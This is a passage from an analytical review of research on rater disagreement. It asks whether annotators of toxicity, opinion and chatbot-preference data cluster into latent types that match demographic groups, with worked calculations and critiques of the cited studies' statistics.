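*You Are What You Annotate* reports that prevalent demographic features vary significantly across its clusters of raters. The raters were 1,481 people aged 50 and over who judged the sentiment of short texts on a five-step scale from very negative to very positive. The method learns a vector for each of the five labels and represents each rater by the average of the vectors for the labels they gave. Two people who use each label at the same rate get the same average, whichever texts they applied the labels to. The clusters therefore group people who use the labels in similar proportions, which is again a matter of rating style. The number of clusters, five, was chosen by looking at a plot.

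The paper describes no statistical test of the link between clusters and demographics, only the reweighted lists of common attributes discussed earlier. In two of the five clusters, the most prevalent age band is "90–99", and in a third it is "100+". In that third cluster, the most prevalent gender is "nonbinary" and the most prevalent education level is "less than high school".

The weighting probably produced these profiles, since it picks the category with the largest share of its own members in the cluster, even when those members are few. The profiles don't show that label counts are related to age or anything else.

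A more recent approach, from 2025, is that of Urbinati and colleagues, who cluster raters by histograms of a hate-speech classifier's errors, as described earlier. When there are only two possible labels, the number behind the histogram has a simple form. If the rater agrees with the majority, it is always zero, whatever the model predicts. If the rater disagrees, it is

$$\delta = 1 - 2p$$

where p is the probability that the model gives to the rater's label. A dissenting label that the model thinks 90% likely has a δ of −0.8, and one that it thinks 10% likely has a δ of 0.8. The bin containing zero thus records how often someone agrees with the majority, as one of the EXIST features does, and the other bins record whether the model takes their side when they don't.

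Urbinati and colleagues interpret a low Jensen-Shannon divergence between the clusters' demographic make-ups as a sign that a model is fair. They conclude that the method reveals hidden discrimination against non-white people and that some models are likely to be fairer than others. These clusters depend on the model as well as the raters, so the result is useful for auditing classifiers but doesn't establish that the raters themselves fall into demographic types.

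### Why groups can differ when clusters don't match them

Average toxicity and offensiveness ratings do differ between groups, as the earlier results for young people, non-native speakers and Hispanic or Latino raters show. Mohammadi and colleagues cite their previous estimate that demographic attributes explain roughly 8% of the variance in sexism ratings. These findings are consistent with the weak matches between clusters and groups.

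One reason is that a difference between groups has only a small effect on how often individuals agree. Suppose that a share a of one group calls a comment toxic, and a share b of another group of the same size. Two people from the same group agree if both say yes or both say no. Averaged over the two groups, the chance of this is a² + b² − a − b + 1. For two people from different groups, it is 2ab − a − b + 1. Subtracting gives

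$$\text{agreement within groups} - \text{agreement across groups} = (a-b)^2$$

If 60% of women and 40% of men call a comment toxic, two people of the same gender agree 52% of the time, and a man and a woman agree 48% of the time. A 20-point gap in ratings therefore produces a 4-point gap in agreement, and a 10-point gap would produce a 1-point gap.

An algorithm that clusters people by agreement has to find this difference in individual pairs. Suppose two raters share ten comments, and for each comment 60% of one gender and 40% of the other choose a given one of two labels. The raters will agree on an average of 5.2 comments if they have the same gender and 4.8 if they don't, with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the gap is too small to show whether a single pair shares a gender. Even with 350 shared items, as in DICES-350, the averages would be 182 and 168, with a standard deviation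 of about 9, so the two ranges would still overlap. But someone who compares 50 women with 50 men over the ten comments will find a difference of about 20 percentage points, which is easy to detect.

The same formula shows when agreement can reveal more than averages do. A group may call some comments toxic more often than others do, and other comments less often. These differences cancel out in the group's overall yes-rate but not in agreement, which depends on their squares. *You Are What You Annotate* gives an example from a small dataset of tweets about Brexit. Six people labelled every tweet as hateful or not, three of them Muslim immigrants to the UK and three non-Muslims. Two non-Muslims but only one Muslim called a tweet hateful when it said that Islam has no place in Europe. All three Muslims but only one non-Muslim called a tweet hateful when it demanded that someone be deported.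 Over both tweets, the non-Muslims said "hateful" three times and the Muslims four times, so their yes-rates are nearly equal.

Agreement was somewhat higher between raters in the same group. Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement corrected for chance, was above 0.40 within the groups, while overall it ranged from 0.20 to 0.60. With only six raters, individual differences could easily explain the higher agreement. Raters who shared a background still disagreed a lot, even though the tweets were about their own community.

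Differences between groups can also come from types without making the types match the groups. Suppose that one type of rater calls a comment toxic 80% of the time and another type does so 20% of the time. If 54% of women and 46% of men belong to the stricter type, women will call the comment toxic 52.4% of the time and men 47.6% of the time. In general, if group membership affects ratings only through type,

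$$\text{gap between groups} = \text{gap in type membership} \times \text{gap between types}$$

which in this case is 8 points × 0.6 = 4.8 points. The difference between men and women is real, and a large dataset would reveal it. But both types contain almost equal numbers of men and women, and Cramér's V is only 0.08. In a pool the size of the English EXIST raters, that would usually not be significant.

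The equation also limits how far the two findings can diverge. If women called the comment toxic 20 points more often than men, their type membership would have to differ by 33 points, and a test with 348 raters would almost certainly detect that. So groups can rate very differently and still be unrelated to the clusters only if group membership affects ratings in some way other than through type, or if the clustering features omit whatever the groups disagree about. Yes-rates omit a lot of information, as the Brexit tweets show.

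### Political leaning

Party or ideology should be easier to detect from ratings than gender when a task consists of political questions. If 80% of one party and 20% of another agree with a statement, two members of the same party give the same answer 68% of the time, and two members of different parties 32% of the time. With 20 such statements, two people from the same party would give the same answer on about 14 and two from different parties on about 6, with a standard deviation of roughly 2. This gap is large enough to separate most people by party using only their answers, but groups rarely differ this much in their toxicity ratings.

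Vitsakis, Parekh and Konstas (2024), in *Voices in a Crowd*, looked for political clusters in two datasets with political content. In one, 784 people judged whether sentences from news articles were biased. In the other, 398 people said whether they agreed with statements about global warming. Both groups of raters leaned left. Of the media-bias raters, 44% were left-leaning and 27% right-leaning, and of the global-warming raters, 46% were Democrats and 21% Republicans.

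Vitsakis and colleagues clustered individual labels rather than raters. They trained a model to predict each person's label from the text and a rater ID, with no information about politics or education. They then compressed the model's internal representation of each label to two dimensions and clustered these points with k-means. A single person's labels can thus end up in many clusters. This suits people who have left-wing views on one subject and right-wing views on another, but the results can't be compared directly with clusters of people.

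The best-performing model produced 19 clusters for media bias and 15 for global warming. Since 19 was the most the search allowed, the media-bias data may have no natural number of clusters. To test whether clusters matched political groups, Vitsakis and colleagues called a cluster "prototypical" if its political make-up differed from that of the whole dataset by more than 10%. They applied the same test to education.

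| Dataset | Clusters | Prototypical for politics | Prototypical for education |
|---|---|---|---|
| Media bias | 19 | 7 | 4 |
| Global warming | 15 | 6 | 3 |

The threshold doesn't account for chance. There are about 41 raters for each of the 19 media-bias clusters. If each person's labels all fell in one cluster and people were assigned to clusters at random, the share of left-leaning raters would be off by more than 10 percentage points in about a fifth of clusters. At least one of the three political shares (left, centre and right) would be off by that much in roughly a third, close to the observed 7 out of 19. In reality, each person's labels are spread over several clusters, which should make chance deviations less common, but how much less depends on how far the model separates individuals.

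Vitsakis and colleagues acknowledge this last problem. They suggest that training on rater IDs may give the model an easier signal to learn than shared behaviour, and when they used another compression method, clusters formed mostly around individual raters or similar sentences. The problem also appears in their results with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that chooses the number of clusters itself. For media bias, one model produced 862 clusters, every one prototypical for both politics and education. A cluster that contains only one person's labels will always consist entirely of one political leaning, so a measure like this improves as clusters get smaller.

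Some individual clusters are harder to explain by chance. In one global-warming cluster, 66% of the labels came from Republicans, who made up 21% of all raters. Even if the cluster represented only 27 people, an average share of the 398 raters, the Republican share would be more than five standard deviations above the expected figure. Highly educated people were also over-represented. The cluster's labels were less often neutral than those in other clusters, and they included agreement with a statement that oil sands produce a tiny fraction of global emissions. Another cluster was 66% Democratic and 18% Republican, a smaller departure from the overall pool, which was 46% Democratic.

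Even the mostly Republican cluster matches Republicans poorly as a group. About a third of its labels come from people who aren't Republicans, and it contains only about a fifth of the labels that Republicans gave, assuming that it is of average size and that Republicans rated as much as other people. A cluster of average size contains about one-fifteenth of all labels, and 66% of that is about 4.4% of the total, while Republicans gave about 21%.

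The largest clusters in politically loaded data don't always reflect politics, either. *You Are What You Annotate* applies its averaging method to 819 people who had marked tweets about Black Lives Matter, elections and Covid-19 as offensive or not. It plots the raters along a continuous band and suggests that their position may reflect political beliefs. But the method would arrange any raters along a line from lenient to strict, whatever their politics, because the dataset has only two labels. The average of two vectors always lies on the straight line between them, at a point that depends only on how often the person chose each label. The dataset includes no public information about the raters' political views, so readers can't check whether conservatives and liberals sit at different ends.

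## For toxicity ratings and survey opinions, do types predict better than group labels?

Clusters that match no demographic group may still predict how their members will rate something new. For toxicity ratings, they predict better than group labels, which barely help. For political opinions, a full set of group labels predicts slightly better than clusters. The comparison favors clusters, though, because they use a person's own ratings.

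The most detailed evidence comes from Sorensen and colleagues, who tested their value profiles against group labels on DICES-990, the Kumar data and OpinionQA.

### From ratings to a profile and back

The encoder is the language model that writes a person's value profile. It is told to describe general beliefs that could apply in other situations, and it is allowed to speculate. One profile from DICES includes "High tolerance for offensive language and behavior" and "Narrow definition of toxicity". A second model, the decoder, takes the profile and a new item and returns a probability for each rating the person could give.

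Sorensen and colleagues used existing language models as encoders without further training, and Gemini 1.5 Pro gave the best results overall. For the decoder, they fine-tuned a 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 on half of the raters and tested it on the other half. They also split each person's ratings at random into "fit" ratings, which the encoder could use, and held-out ratings for the decoder to predict. The decoder's training included no ratings from the test raters, so its predictions for each of them depended on the description it received. For comparison, they trained other decoders that received a person's group labels, the fit ratings themselves, or nothing about the person.

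A decoder could treat profiles as arbitrary codes and ignore their meaning. To check this, the researchers gave Gemini two profiles and two sets of predicted probabilities for the same item, and asked it to match them. Gemini was right 80% to 96% of the time, depending on the dataset, compared with 50% for guessing. The researchers made the task easier by choosing the profiles whose predictions differed most, but the result still suggests that predictions reflect the meaning of the profiles.

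### Measuring usable information

To compare descriptions of a rater, Sorensen and colleagues measured how much each one reduces the decoder's log loss on held-out ratings. If g(r) is the description of rater r, and the test contains N ratings y of items x, the loss is

$$H(g) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum \ln p\big(y \mid x, g(r)\big)$$

and the usable information is

$$I(g) = H(\text{nothing}) - H(g)$$

The loss is low when the decoder gives a high probability to people's actual ratings. On OpinionQA, the loss is 0.987 when the decoder has no information about the person and 0.829 when it is given up to 32 of their other answers. The difference, 0.158 nats (units of information based on natural logarithms), is the usable information in those answers. It raises the geometric mean of the probabilities given to people's actual answers from 37% to 44%.

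A low score for group labels doesn't prove that they contain nothing useful, because a decoder can fail to use information that it has. On the Kumar data, the importance of religion to a rater provides 0.010 nats of usable information by itself, but all 18 recorded attributes together provide only 0.003. Extra attributes can't remove information, so the decoder must have learned to use religion less well when it came with the 17 others.

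### Clustering raters by profile

Individual profiles aren't types, since everyone has their own. To get types, Sorensen and colleagues look for a few profiles that can stand in for all the others:

1. Pick 100 of the profiles at random as candidates.
2. For every item and every candidate profile, have the decoder predict the probability of each rating.
3. For every rater and every candidate, add up the log loss on the rater's fit ratings.
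4. Start with a set of C candidates, where C is the number of clusters wanted. Keep all but one fixed, and replace that one with whichever candidate gives the lowest total loss when each rater joins their best-fitting profile. Repeat for each profile in the set until nothing changes.
5. Train a new decoder that receives the profile of a rater's cluster instead of the rater's own.
6. Assign each test rater to the profile with the lowest loss on their fit ratings, and use it to predict their held-out ratings.

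If L(r, v) is the loss from using profile v for rater r, step 4 looks for the set V that minimises

$$\sum_{r} \min_{v \in V} L(r,v)$$

Suppose someone gives three ratings. One cluster's profile assigns those ratings probabilities of 70%, 60% and 80%, for a total loss of 1.09. Another's assigns them 40%, 50% and 30%, for a total loss of 2.81. The person joins the first cluster because its loss is lower. This method is close to the mixture model described at the start, except that each person belongs entirely to one type.

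Raters don't need to have any items in common, because the decoder can apply any profile to any item. Unlike in the EXIST clusters, a rater who happened to see worse comments should not be grouped with the strict raters, as long as the decoder accounts for how bad the comments were.

### How clusters compare with group labels

The table gives usable information in nats. The rows for past ratings show how well the decoder does when it receives up to the stated number of a person's fit ratings directly.

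| What the decoder knows about a rater | DICES-990 | Kumar data | OpinionQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best single group label | 0.002 (country) | 0.010 (importance of religion) | 0.091 (ideology) |
| All group labels | 0.002 | 0.003 | 0.128 |
| Which of 2 clusters | 0.064 | −0.004 | 0.088 |
| Which of 4 clusters | 0.093 | 0.029 | 0.109 |
| Which of 8 clusters | 0.098 | 0.036 | 0.121 |
| Own value profile | 0.074 | 0.060 | 0.117 |
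| Own profile and all group labels | 0.070 | 0.059 | 0.158 |
| 1 past rating | 0.025 | 0.016 | 0.023 |
| 4 past ratings | 0.066 | 0.047 | 0.081 |
| 8 past ratings | 0.089 | 0.069 | 0.117 |
| 16 past ratings | 0.105 | 0.069 | 0.143 |
| 32 past ratings | Not tested | 0.079 | 0.158 |

On DICES, two clusters carry far more information than country, the best group label. Sorensen and colleagues report that two clusters preserve 60% of the usable information in a rater's past ratings, and eight preserve 93%. Accuracy on held-out ratings is 71.8% with no information about the rater, 71.6% with country and 75.6% with two clusters.

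For OpinionQA, they report that two clusters preserve 51%, although their detailed results imply 56% (0.088 out of 0.158). Either way, two clusters predict about as well as political ideology, and it takes four to predict better. Even then the difference is small, with 60.1% accuracy for four clusters, 59.2% for ideology and 52.0% when neither is used.

On the Kumar data, knowing which of two clusters a rater belongs to predicts ratings no better than knowing nothing about the rater. Four clusters predict better than knowing how important religion is to the rater. But even eight clusters preserve less than half of the information in 32 past ratings, while an individual profile preserves 76%. Raters in this dataset may differ in too many ways for a few types to capture, or the search may have missed better types, and Sorensen and colleagues can't rule out either explanation.

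The main exception also comes from OpinionQA, where all eleven group labels together carry more information than an individual value profile or any of the clusterings, and slightly more than eight of a person's past answers. This result comes almost entirely from a few labels. The attributes that the researchers class as values gave the decoder 0.106 nats of usable information on their own, while those they class as identity gave it 0.015, less than a single past answer. Sex alone gave 0.002 and race alone gave 0.004. The "ideology" label is a person's own description of their political views, so its success here is one opinion predicting other opinions, which is little evidence about whether age, race or gender would do the same.

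Sorensen and colleagues conclude that profiles and group labels together usually predict best. This clearly holds for OpinionQA, where the combination predicts as well as 32 past answers. But on the two toxicity datasets, adding group labels to a profile makes no difference beyond noise.

Types did worse on a smaller dataset of British opinions, with 259 people and about 12 answers each. None of the clusterings predicted better than knowing nothing about the person. The profile and group labels again worked best together, improving prediction by 0.053 nats, compared with 0.022 for the profile alone and 0.016 for the labels alone. The researchers warn that results from so few answers are noisy. Still, the evidence that types predict survey opinions well comes from one American poll.

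### Who is in the clusters

The OpinionQA clusters largely reproduce political ideology. With two clusters, one consists almost entirely of self-described conservatives and the other mostly of self-described liberals, even though the algorithm did not use these labels. This match is much closer than any in the sexism and irony studies, and it fits the earlier calculation that about 20 answers to political questions should be enough to identify a person's side.

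By contrast, the four DICES clusters have nearly the same mix of gender, age, ethnicity, education and country. The two-cluster version mostly separates people by their overall sensitivity to toxicity.

Sorensen and colleagues inferred these patterns from charts of each cluster's make-up, and with only 160 raters in DICES, they could have missed a moderate association. For an attribute with two values, a chi-squared test would miss a Cramér's V of 0.2 almost half the time. But the prediction results support the charts. Since clusters predict ratings well, country and ethnicity should also predict ratings if they are closely associated with cluster. Country provides only 0.002 nats of information about ratings, and ethnicity provides none.

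### How much history the clusters use

These tests used many ratings from each person to choose their cluster. Sorensen and colleagues picked the number at random for each person, from two to all but two of their ratings. People in DICES-990 have about 400 ratings each, so the algorithm could use around 200 of them on average. The averages are about 37 for OpinionQA and 21 for the Kumar data.

This also affects the percentages, because the 100% mark for DICES is what the decoder achieves when it sees 16 past ratings, while the clusters were chosen using 200. The "60% preserved" figure is therefore probably higher than the share the clusters preserve of what could be learned from 200 ratings.

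The rows for past ratings allow a fairer comparison. On DICES, four of a person's past ratings are as informative as knowing which of two clusters they belong to. On the Kumar data, two past ratings (0.028) are as informative as knowing which of four clusters they belong to. So if a developer already has a few ratings from each person and only wants accurate predictions, it may be better to give the model those ratings directly. But clusters are easier to inspect, and a company that stores only a person's cluster knows less about them than one that stores a personal profile.

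On both toxicity datasets, a single past rating is more informative than all the group labels combined. On OpinionQA, ideology is as informative as between four and eight past answers, and all eleven labels together are as informative as between eight and sixteen. These figures come from decoders that received the ratings directly. It is unknown how many ratings the clustering algorithm needs to assign people to clusters well, and Sorensen and colleagues leave the effect of the number of ratings on value profiles to future work.

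The eight DICES clusters predict ratings better than people's own profiles do, even though each cluster uses a profile that the encoder wrote for somebody else. This is probably because the encoder writes a person's profile in one attempt, without checking how well it predicts their ratings, while the clustering algorithm tests every candidate profile on those ratings and keeps the best. Part of the clusters' success on DICES may therefore come from this testing rather than from people really falling into eight types.

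### When group labels act as an ID

If a model predicts better after it receives group labels, it may have learned how groups differ. It may also have used the labels to recognise individuals, or benefited from having more parameters.

The 2023 experiment by Orlikowski and colleagues addresses the last possibility by including randomly shuffled groups. For raters aged 18–24, adding layers for the real age groups raised macro F1 from 59.4 to 60.4, but adding layers for the shuffled groups raised it to 60.5. The shuffled version had the highest average score for most groups in the study, although the differences weren't significant.

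Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Demographics*, tested whether models use group labels to recognise people. They combined five datasets in which Americans had rated texts for intimacy, offensiveness, politeness, safety or sentiment, with 2,614 raters and 147,297 ratings in all. The safety ratings came from DICES-350. They fine-tuned Llama 3, a language model with 8 billion parameters, to predict individual ratings from four kinds of input:

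- the text alone
- the text and the rater's age, gender, race and education
- the text and an ID number unique to the rater
- the text, the attributes and the ID

If a rater appears many times in training, the model can learn to associate their ID number with how they tend to rate. The ID, which is meaningless by itself, then acts as a per-person term.

When the test contained new texts but the same people, attributes improved predictions on all five tasks. IDs improved them much more, and adding attributes to IDs made no substantial difference. When the test contained new people, attributes and IDs improved predictions negligibly, if at all, over the text alone. This was inevitable for IDs, since the model had never seen the new people's IDs. But if the model had learned that older people tend to rate certain texts as ruder, that should have improved its predictions for new older people.

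To find out what the model had learned instead, Orlikowski and colleagues compared raters whose combination of the four attributes was unique with raters who shared theirs with many others. Including the attributes helped most for the unique raters and did not consistently help for the others. If only one rater is a Hispanic woman aged 40–44 with a college degree, those four labels identify her as precisely as an ID number does.

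In their test of new people, the same texts could appear in training and testing with ratings from different people. Lo, Casola and colleagues (2025) point this out in *PERSEVAL*, a framework for evaluating models of individual raters, and consider it a possible leak with unpredictable effects. It could have helped the model that used attributes, by letting it memorise how particular groups rated a text. It could also have made the text-only model harder to beat, because that model had already seen how other people rated the same text.

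The 2025 study included neither political questions nor political attributes, so it doesn't contradict the strong results for group labels on OpinionQA. It also can't rule out small group effects, which a model may not be able to learn from a few hundred raters.

### Models that report gains from demographics

Several newer papers do report that group labels improve predictions. One of them, *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (Xu, Derricks and colleagues, 2025), presents DeM-MoE. This model is a mixture of experts, a network with several subnetworks, called experts, of which only a few process each input. A component called a gate selects two or three experts based on the text and on learned vectors for the rater and the rater's demographic attributes. A weighted sum of the selected experts' outputs predicts the rating.

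Xu and colleagues compared DeM-MoE with five other models on five datasets, using the average absolute error.

| Model | Text | Rater identity | Demographics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix factorisation | No | Yes | No |
| ModernBERT | Yes | No | No |
| Llama with a written description of the rater | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Annotation and annotator embeddings | Yes | Yes | No |
| Jury Learning | Yes | Yes | Yes |
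| DeM-MoE | Yes | Yes | Yes |

DeM-MoE had the lowest error for every demographic group on the Kumar data. It also did best for most groups on offensiveness and on a dataset about how doctors speak to patients. The Llama model did best on DICES-350.

The baselines thus include rater identity, which answers one of the main objections. But none of the five is a version of DeM-MoE with shuffled groups or without demographics. DeM-MoE differs from the embedding model, which uses identity but no demographics, in its experts, training objective and use of group labels, and any of these could explain its lower error. Jury Learning also uses both identity and demographics but did much worse than DeM-MoE on the Kumar data, so the architecture clearly matters.

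Most test raters also appeared in the training data, with an overlap of 85% to 92% in four of the datasets. The overlap was only 40% in the Kumar data, so DeM-MoE had to predict ratings from many people who weren't in its training data, for whom only the text and their group labels could help. Its success there is the study's best evidence that demographics are useful, though the evidence would be stronger if Xu and colleagues had reported results for new and previously seen raters separately.

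Sorensen and colleagues found almost no information in the group labels of the Kumar raters, but their sample had 864 people, while Xu and colleagues' had 17,172. The larger sample may contain group patterns that a model can't learn from the smaller one. *When Does Demographic Information Help?* (2026), a study of hate-speech detection, lists four conditions that favour demographic information: more training data, clearer training examples, more ambiguous test examples, and more overlap between the demographic groups in the training and test sets. It also found that demographics can make predictions worse for unambiguous texts.

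Xu and colleagues also report that DeM-MoE's experts specialise in different demographic groups. This is weak evidence that raters fall into demographic types, because the gate receives group labels and part of the training objective rewards specialisation within demographic categories.

*Learning Who Disagrees* (Shetty, Weerasooriya and colleagues, April 2026) presents DiADEM, a model that learns how much weight to give each demographic attribute when describing a rater. Its training also penalises wrong predictions of how much people disagree about an item. The abstract reports substantial gains over language models acting as judges and over neural baselines on DICES and on VOICED, a dataset about political offence. It does not specify whether any of the baselines used rater identity or shuffled groups.

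The abstract gives two further results as evidence that demographics matter. One is a 0.75 correlation between predicted and actual disagreement on DICES. But some conversations divide people more than others, and a model could learn which ones from the text alone.

DiADEM also gave race and age the largest weights, whereas Sorensen and colleagues found that neither attribute helps to predict new raters on DICES. Both findings can be true if DiADEM uses the attributes partly to identify individual raters from its training data. According to Xu and colleagues, the 123 raters of DICES-350 have 48 combinations of demographic attributes, an average of fewer than three people per combination. Attributes with many categories would be the most useful for telling these people apart. Testing DiADEM on new raters, or with shuffled attributes, would show whether this explains the weights.

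Group labels can also improve predictions for reasons that have little to do with the individual rater. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (2026) divides each prediction into a baseline for the whole crowd and a shift for the rater's demographics. Adding demographics made the estimated baseline more accurate, although a text's average rating should not depend on which rater the model is predicting. If a study reports only the total error, this improvement will look as if the model has learned how groups differ.

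Other studies address different questions. Zhang and Coltekin (2026), in *Modeling Human Perspectives with Socio-Demographic Representations*, report that their way of representing demographic attributes outperforms simply joining them to the text. This compares two uses of demographics, so it doesn't show what demographics add to a person's rating history. Gupta, De-Arteaga and Lease (2026), in *A Scalable MTL Framework for Modeling Demographic Disagreements in Annotation Tasks*, aim to predict the judgments of groups, for cases where the people a post targets should have more say about whether it is toxic. Group membership is the natural input for that task, and a latent type would be a poor substitute because it may contain few members of the targeted group. Orlikowski and colleagues likewise expected group layers to help more on texts about the groups than on the broad mix of comments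 in the Kumar data.

### People who have never rated anything

For someone who has rated nothing, an algorithm that uses types can only average the predictions of all the types, weighted by how common they are:

$$p(y \mid x) = \sum_k \pi_k \, p_k(y \mid x)$$

This is the same as knowing nothing about the person. A group label can improve on it only by changing the weights π_k or by affecting ratings other than through type.

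Suppose two types are equally common, and one agrees with a political statement 80% of the time and the other 20%. The prediction for a newcomer is then 50%. If 90% of conservatives belong to the second type, the prediction for a conservative falls to 26%. If conservatives are evenly divided between the types, it stays at 50%. One answer to a similar question would identify the person's type with 80% probability, and two answers that indicate the same type would do so with 94%. In the 90% case, the label therefore predicts type better than one answer but not as well as two matching answers.

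OpinionQA resembles the first case, so asking newcomers about their ideology is a sensible start. A survey company that already has all eleven labels for a person can predict their answers about as well from those labels as from ten of their previous answers. The toxicity data resembles the second case. Sorensen and colleagues tested group labels on people who were new to the decoder, so a developer with training sets the size of DICES and the Kumar data could expect the same near-zero figures for new raters. Asking each newcomer to rate one comment would help more than using their group labels.

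In their evaluation, Lo and colleagues separate the people who supply training data from the people who later use the system. They argue that a model needs either a new user's traits or some of their ratings to infer their preferences. A developer can add a few ratings from new users to the training data, or give those ratings to a trained model when it makes a prediction.

Which ratings a developer asks for may matter more than how many. Zhang and Coltekin report that Kanclerz and colleagues (2021) showed that even a few ratings of highly controversial texts can make personalised models significantly better than general ones. *Examining the Utility of Self-disclosure Types for Modeling Annotators of Social Norms* (2025) predicted people's verdicts on social norms from what they had written on Reddit. Demographic statements were more useful than any other type of self-disclosure, but five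 past comments chosen for their similarity to the case at hand worked better. Those five also gave better results than many or all of a person's posts.

Collecting more ratings from people with unusual views won't necessarily make their ratings easier to predict. In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) used a large collection of datasets to test several kinds of models that predict individual ratings. The models did better for raters who tended to agree with others, but not significantly better for raters who had supplied more ratings.

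## Do preferences between chatbot answers divide along group lines?

Demographic groups differ in what they ask chatbots and, to some extent, in which models they rate highest. There is much less evidence that they want different answers to the same question. This may be partly because the answers raters compare in most datasets are so alike that people with different values have little to disagree about.

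### Topics in PRISM

PRISM raters wrote their own prompts, so differences in what groups ask can look like differences in what they prefer. Kirk and colleagues used a clustering algorithm to sort about 70% of the opening prompts into 22 topics. The rest did not fit any topic. For each topic, they ran a regression that used the rater's gender, age, region of birth, ethnicity and religion to predict whether a conversation was about that topic. The regression also controlled for conversation type, because the instructions asked each rater for two conversations about anything, two about their values and two about something controversial.

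Eleven percent of the coefficients were significant at the 1% level, compared with the roughly 1% expected by chance. Women and non-binary people talked about gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did. Older people talked more about elections and travel. Black participants talked less about climate change than white participants did. Americans asked about abortion more often than people in any other region.

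No topic came from only one group. Kirk and colleagues also looked for small sets of nearly identical prompts. In 84% of these sets, the people who wrote the prompts were at least as demographically mixed as a random draw of the same size would be on average. In one set, for example, seven religious and seven irreligious people asked whether God exists.

### Model rankings in PRISM

Kirk and colleagues ranked models by people's preferences, using a method related to Google's PageRank. In this method, a hypothetical person moves from model to model, usually to one that beats the current model in raters' comparisons. The more time this person would spend at a model, the higher it ranks.

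The rankings varied by region. PaLM 2 ranked four places lower among Americans than overall, the 7-billion-parameter Llama ranked seven places lower in Asia, and Mistral 7B ranked seven places higher in Africa. They also varied by conversation type. Zephyr 7B did well in controversial conversations and poorly in conversations where people could talk about anything, while Claude 2 did the opposite.

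A regional difference could therefore come from topics rather than tastes. In the paper's example, men might ask more about aliens, and GPT-4 might answer those questions poorly. Kirk and colleagues reduced this problem by ranking the models on 6,669 conversations from 1,246 people who had equal numbers of each conversation type. Topics could still differ within a type, so the rankings don't show how much of a regional difference would remain if everyone asked about the same things.

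A rough calculation suggests that no single topic could explain much of a gap in win rates between groups. Abortion makes up 2% of the opening prompts. Suppose it made up 4% of Americans' prompts and 1% of everyone else's, and a model won 20 percentage points more often on abortion than on other topics. Its overall win rate would be only 0.6 points higher among Americans. To produce a 4-point gap, the two groups' topics would have to differ in about a fifth of their conversations.

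Small gaps in win rates can change a ranking by several places when models are close together, as the leading models in PRISM were. When Kirk and colleagues drew random samples of 100 people, first place was spread fairly evenly among the top ten models. The American and British samples account for about 600 of the 1,500 participants, so a region such as Africa or Asia probably contributed no more than one or two hundred. With samples that small, some of the regional changes in rank may be due to chance.

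People still preferred different answers within the sets of nearly identical prompts, so topic can't explain all the disagreement between them. But people can disagree without dividing along group lines, and fourteen people are too few to show whether believers and non-believers want different answers about God.

Preferences between models may also have little to do with values. People gave higher scores to longer answers and to answers that ended in a question, and lower scores to refusals. These and a few similar features explained 6% of the variance in scores. If a model refused prompts from one region more often, it would rank lower there even if people everywhere disliked refusals equally.

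### Who picks the model

Even modest group differences can have practical effects. Kirk and colleagues simulated 100 people choosing a model for everyone. They drew the 100 from the whole American sample, from men only, from white people only, or from people aged 45 and over. They then selected the model those 100 rated highest on average and checked how well it suited the population.

Panels of men tended to choose models that suited the population less well than those chosen by mixed panels. White panels chose models that suited the population better on average but suited non-white people less well.

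No model satisfied everyone. The American sample's favourite won 45% of the time when shown alongside three randomly chosen models. Kirk and colleagues conclude that a single model shouldn't be expected to suit everybody. They may be right, but the 45% isn't strong evidence for this, because models answer some prompts better than others. The best model could therefore lose more than half of these contests even if all raters had identical tastes.

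### Five countries

Before building Community Alignment, Zhang and colleagues ran a survey that comes closer to comparing groups on the same answers. YouGov recruited 3,000 people in each of the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. Each person saw 20 of 60 everyday prompts, such as "Who were the Normans?", and chose among four answers to each. Two of the answers expressed opposite values, one was balanced, and one was the default answer of Llama 3.3, a language model from Meta.

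For 70% of the prompts, the opposite values came from two dimensions that the political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel derived from the World Values Survey. One contrasts "traditional" values (religion, family and authority) with "secular-rational" values (reason and individual choice). The other contrasts "survival" values (economic and physical security) with "self-expression" values (tolerance and self-expression). A traditional or survival answer scored 0, a balanced one 0.5, and a secular-rational or self-expression one 1. Each person's score on a dimension was the average of their choices, excluding prompts where they chose the default.

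Scores varied widely within every country, with a single peak near "balanced" and many people towards each end. The distributions for the five countries looked similar. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because the prompts were about everyday, non-political topics, whereas the World Values Survey covers God, abortion and national pride.

A large part of the wide variation within countries could be chance. Each person saw about seven prompts per dimension, and Americans chose the default 61% of the time, so an American's score rests on about three choices. Someone who picked at random among the three non-default answers would score one-third or below, or two-thirds or above, 74% of the time. The single peak gives no sign of separate types, although noise this large could hide them.

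The similarity between countries is more reliable, because averages over 3,000 people are precise. But it leaves out the default answers, which the countries chose at very different rates. Americans chose the default 61% of the time, Italians 53%, the French 51%, Brazilians 45% and Indians 35%. The default usually leaned towards secular-rational or self-expression values, so a preference for it may partly express those values. The preference may also reflect translation, since people read the answers in different languages.

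Even with this gap, country is a weak predictor of an individual's choice. Under the agreement formula given earlier, two people from the same country would agree 53% of the time on whether to take the default, compared with 47% for an American and an Indian.

### Political leaning

Zhang and colleagues report the political leanings of the Community Alignment raters, but not whether preferences differ by leaning. Among the Americans, 33% lean left, 25% are in the centre and 17% lean right. The rest declined to answer or said they don't think of themselves in these terms, as did nearly half the raters in Italy. Only about 47 Italians lean right, so a comparison of left and right there would be imprecise.

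The shared prompts make such a comparison harder still. Researchers need prompts that many people have answered to compare those people directly, and a language model wrote these prompts under instructions to avoid politics, misinformation and civil rights. The dataset is therefore least suited to comparing people on the subjects most likely to divide them by party. Raters could raise political subjects in their own prompts, but then they weren't all judging the same answers.

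### How similar answers hide disagreement

Suppose that a rater u scores an answer by adding up its features, such as clarity or mentions of faith, each multiplied by how much u cares about it. The difference between two answers is then

$$r_u(y_1) - r_u(y_2) = \sum_k w_{uk}\,\big(f_k(y_1) - f_k(y_2)\big)$$

where f_k is the amount of feature k in an answer and w_uk is the weight that u gives it. If both answers contain the same amount of a feature, its term is zero, and the choice reveals nothing about how much the rater cares about it. Collecting more comparisons of this kind doesn't help.

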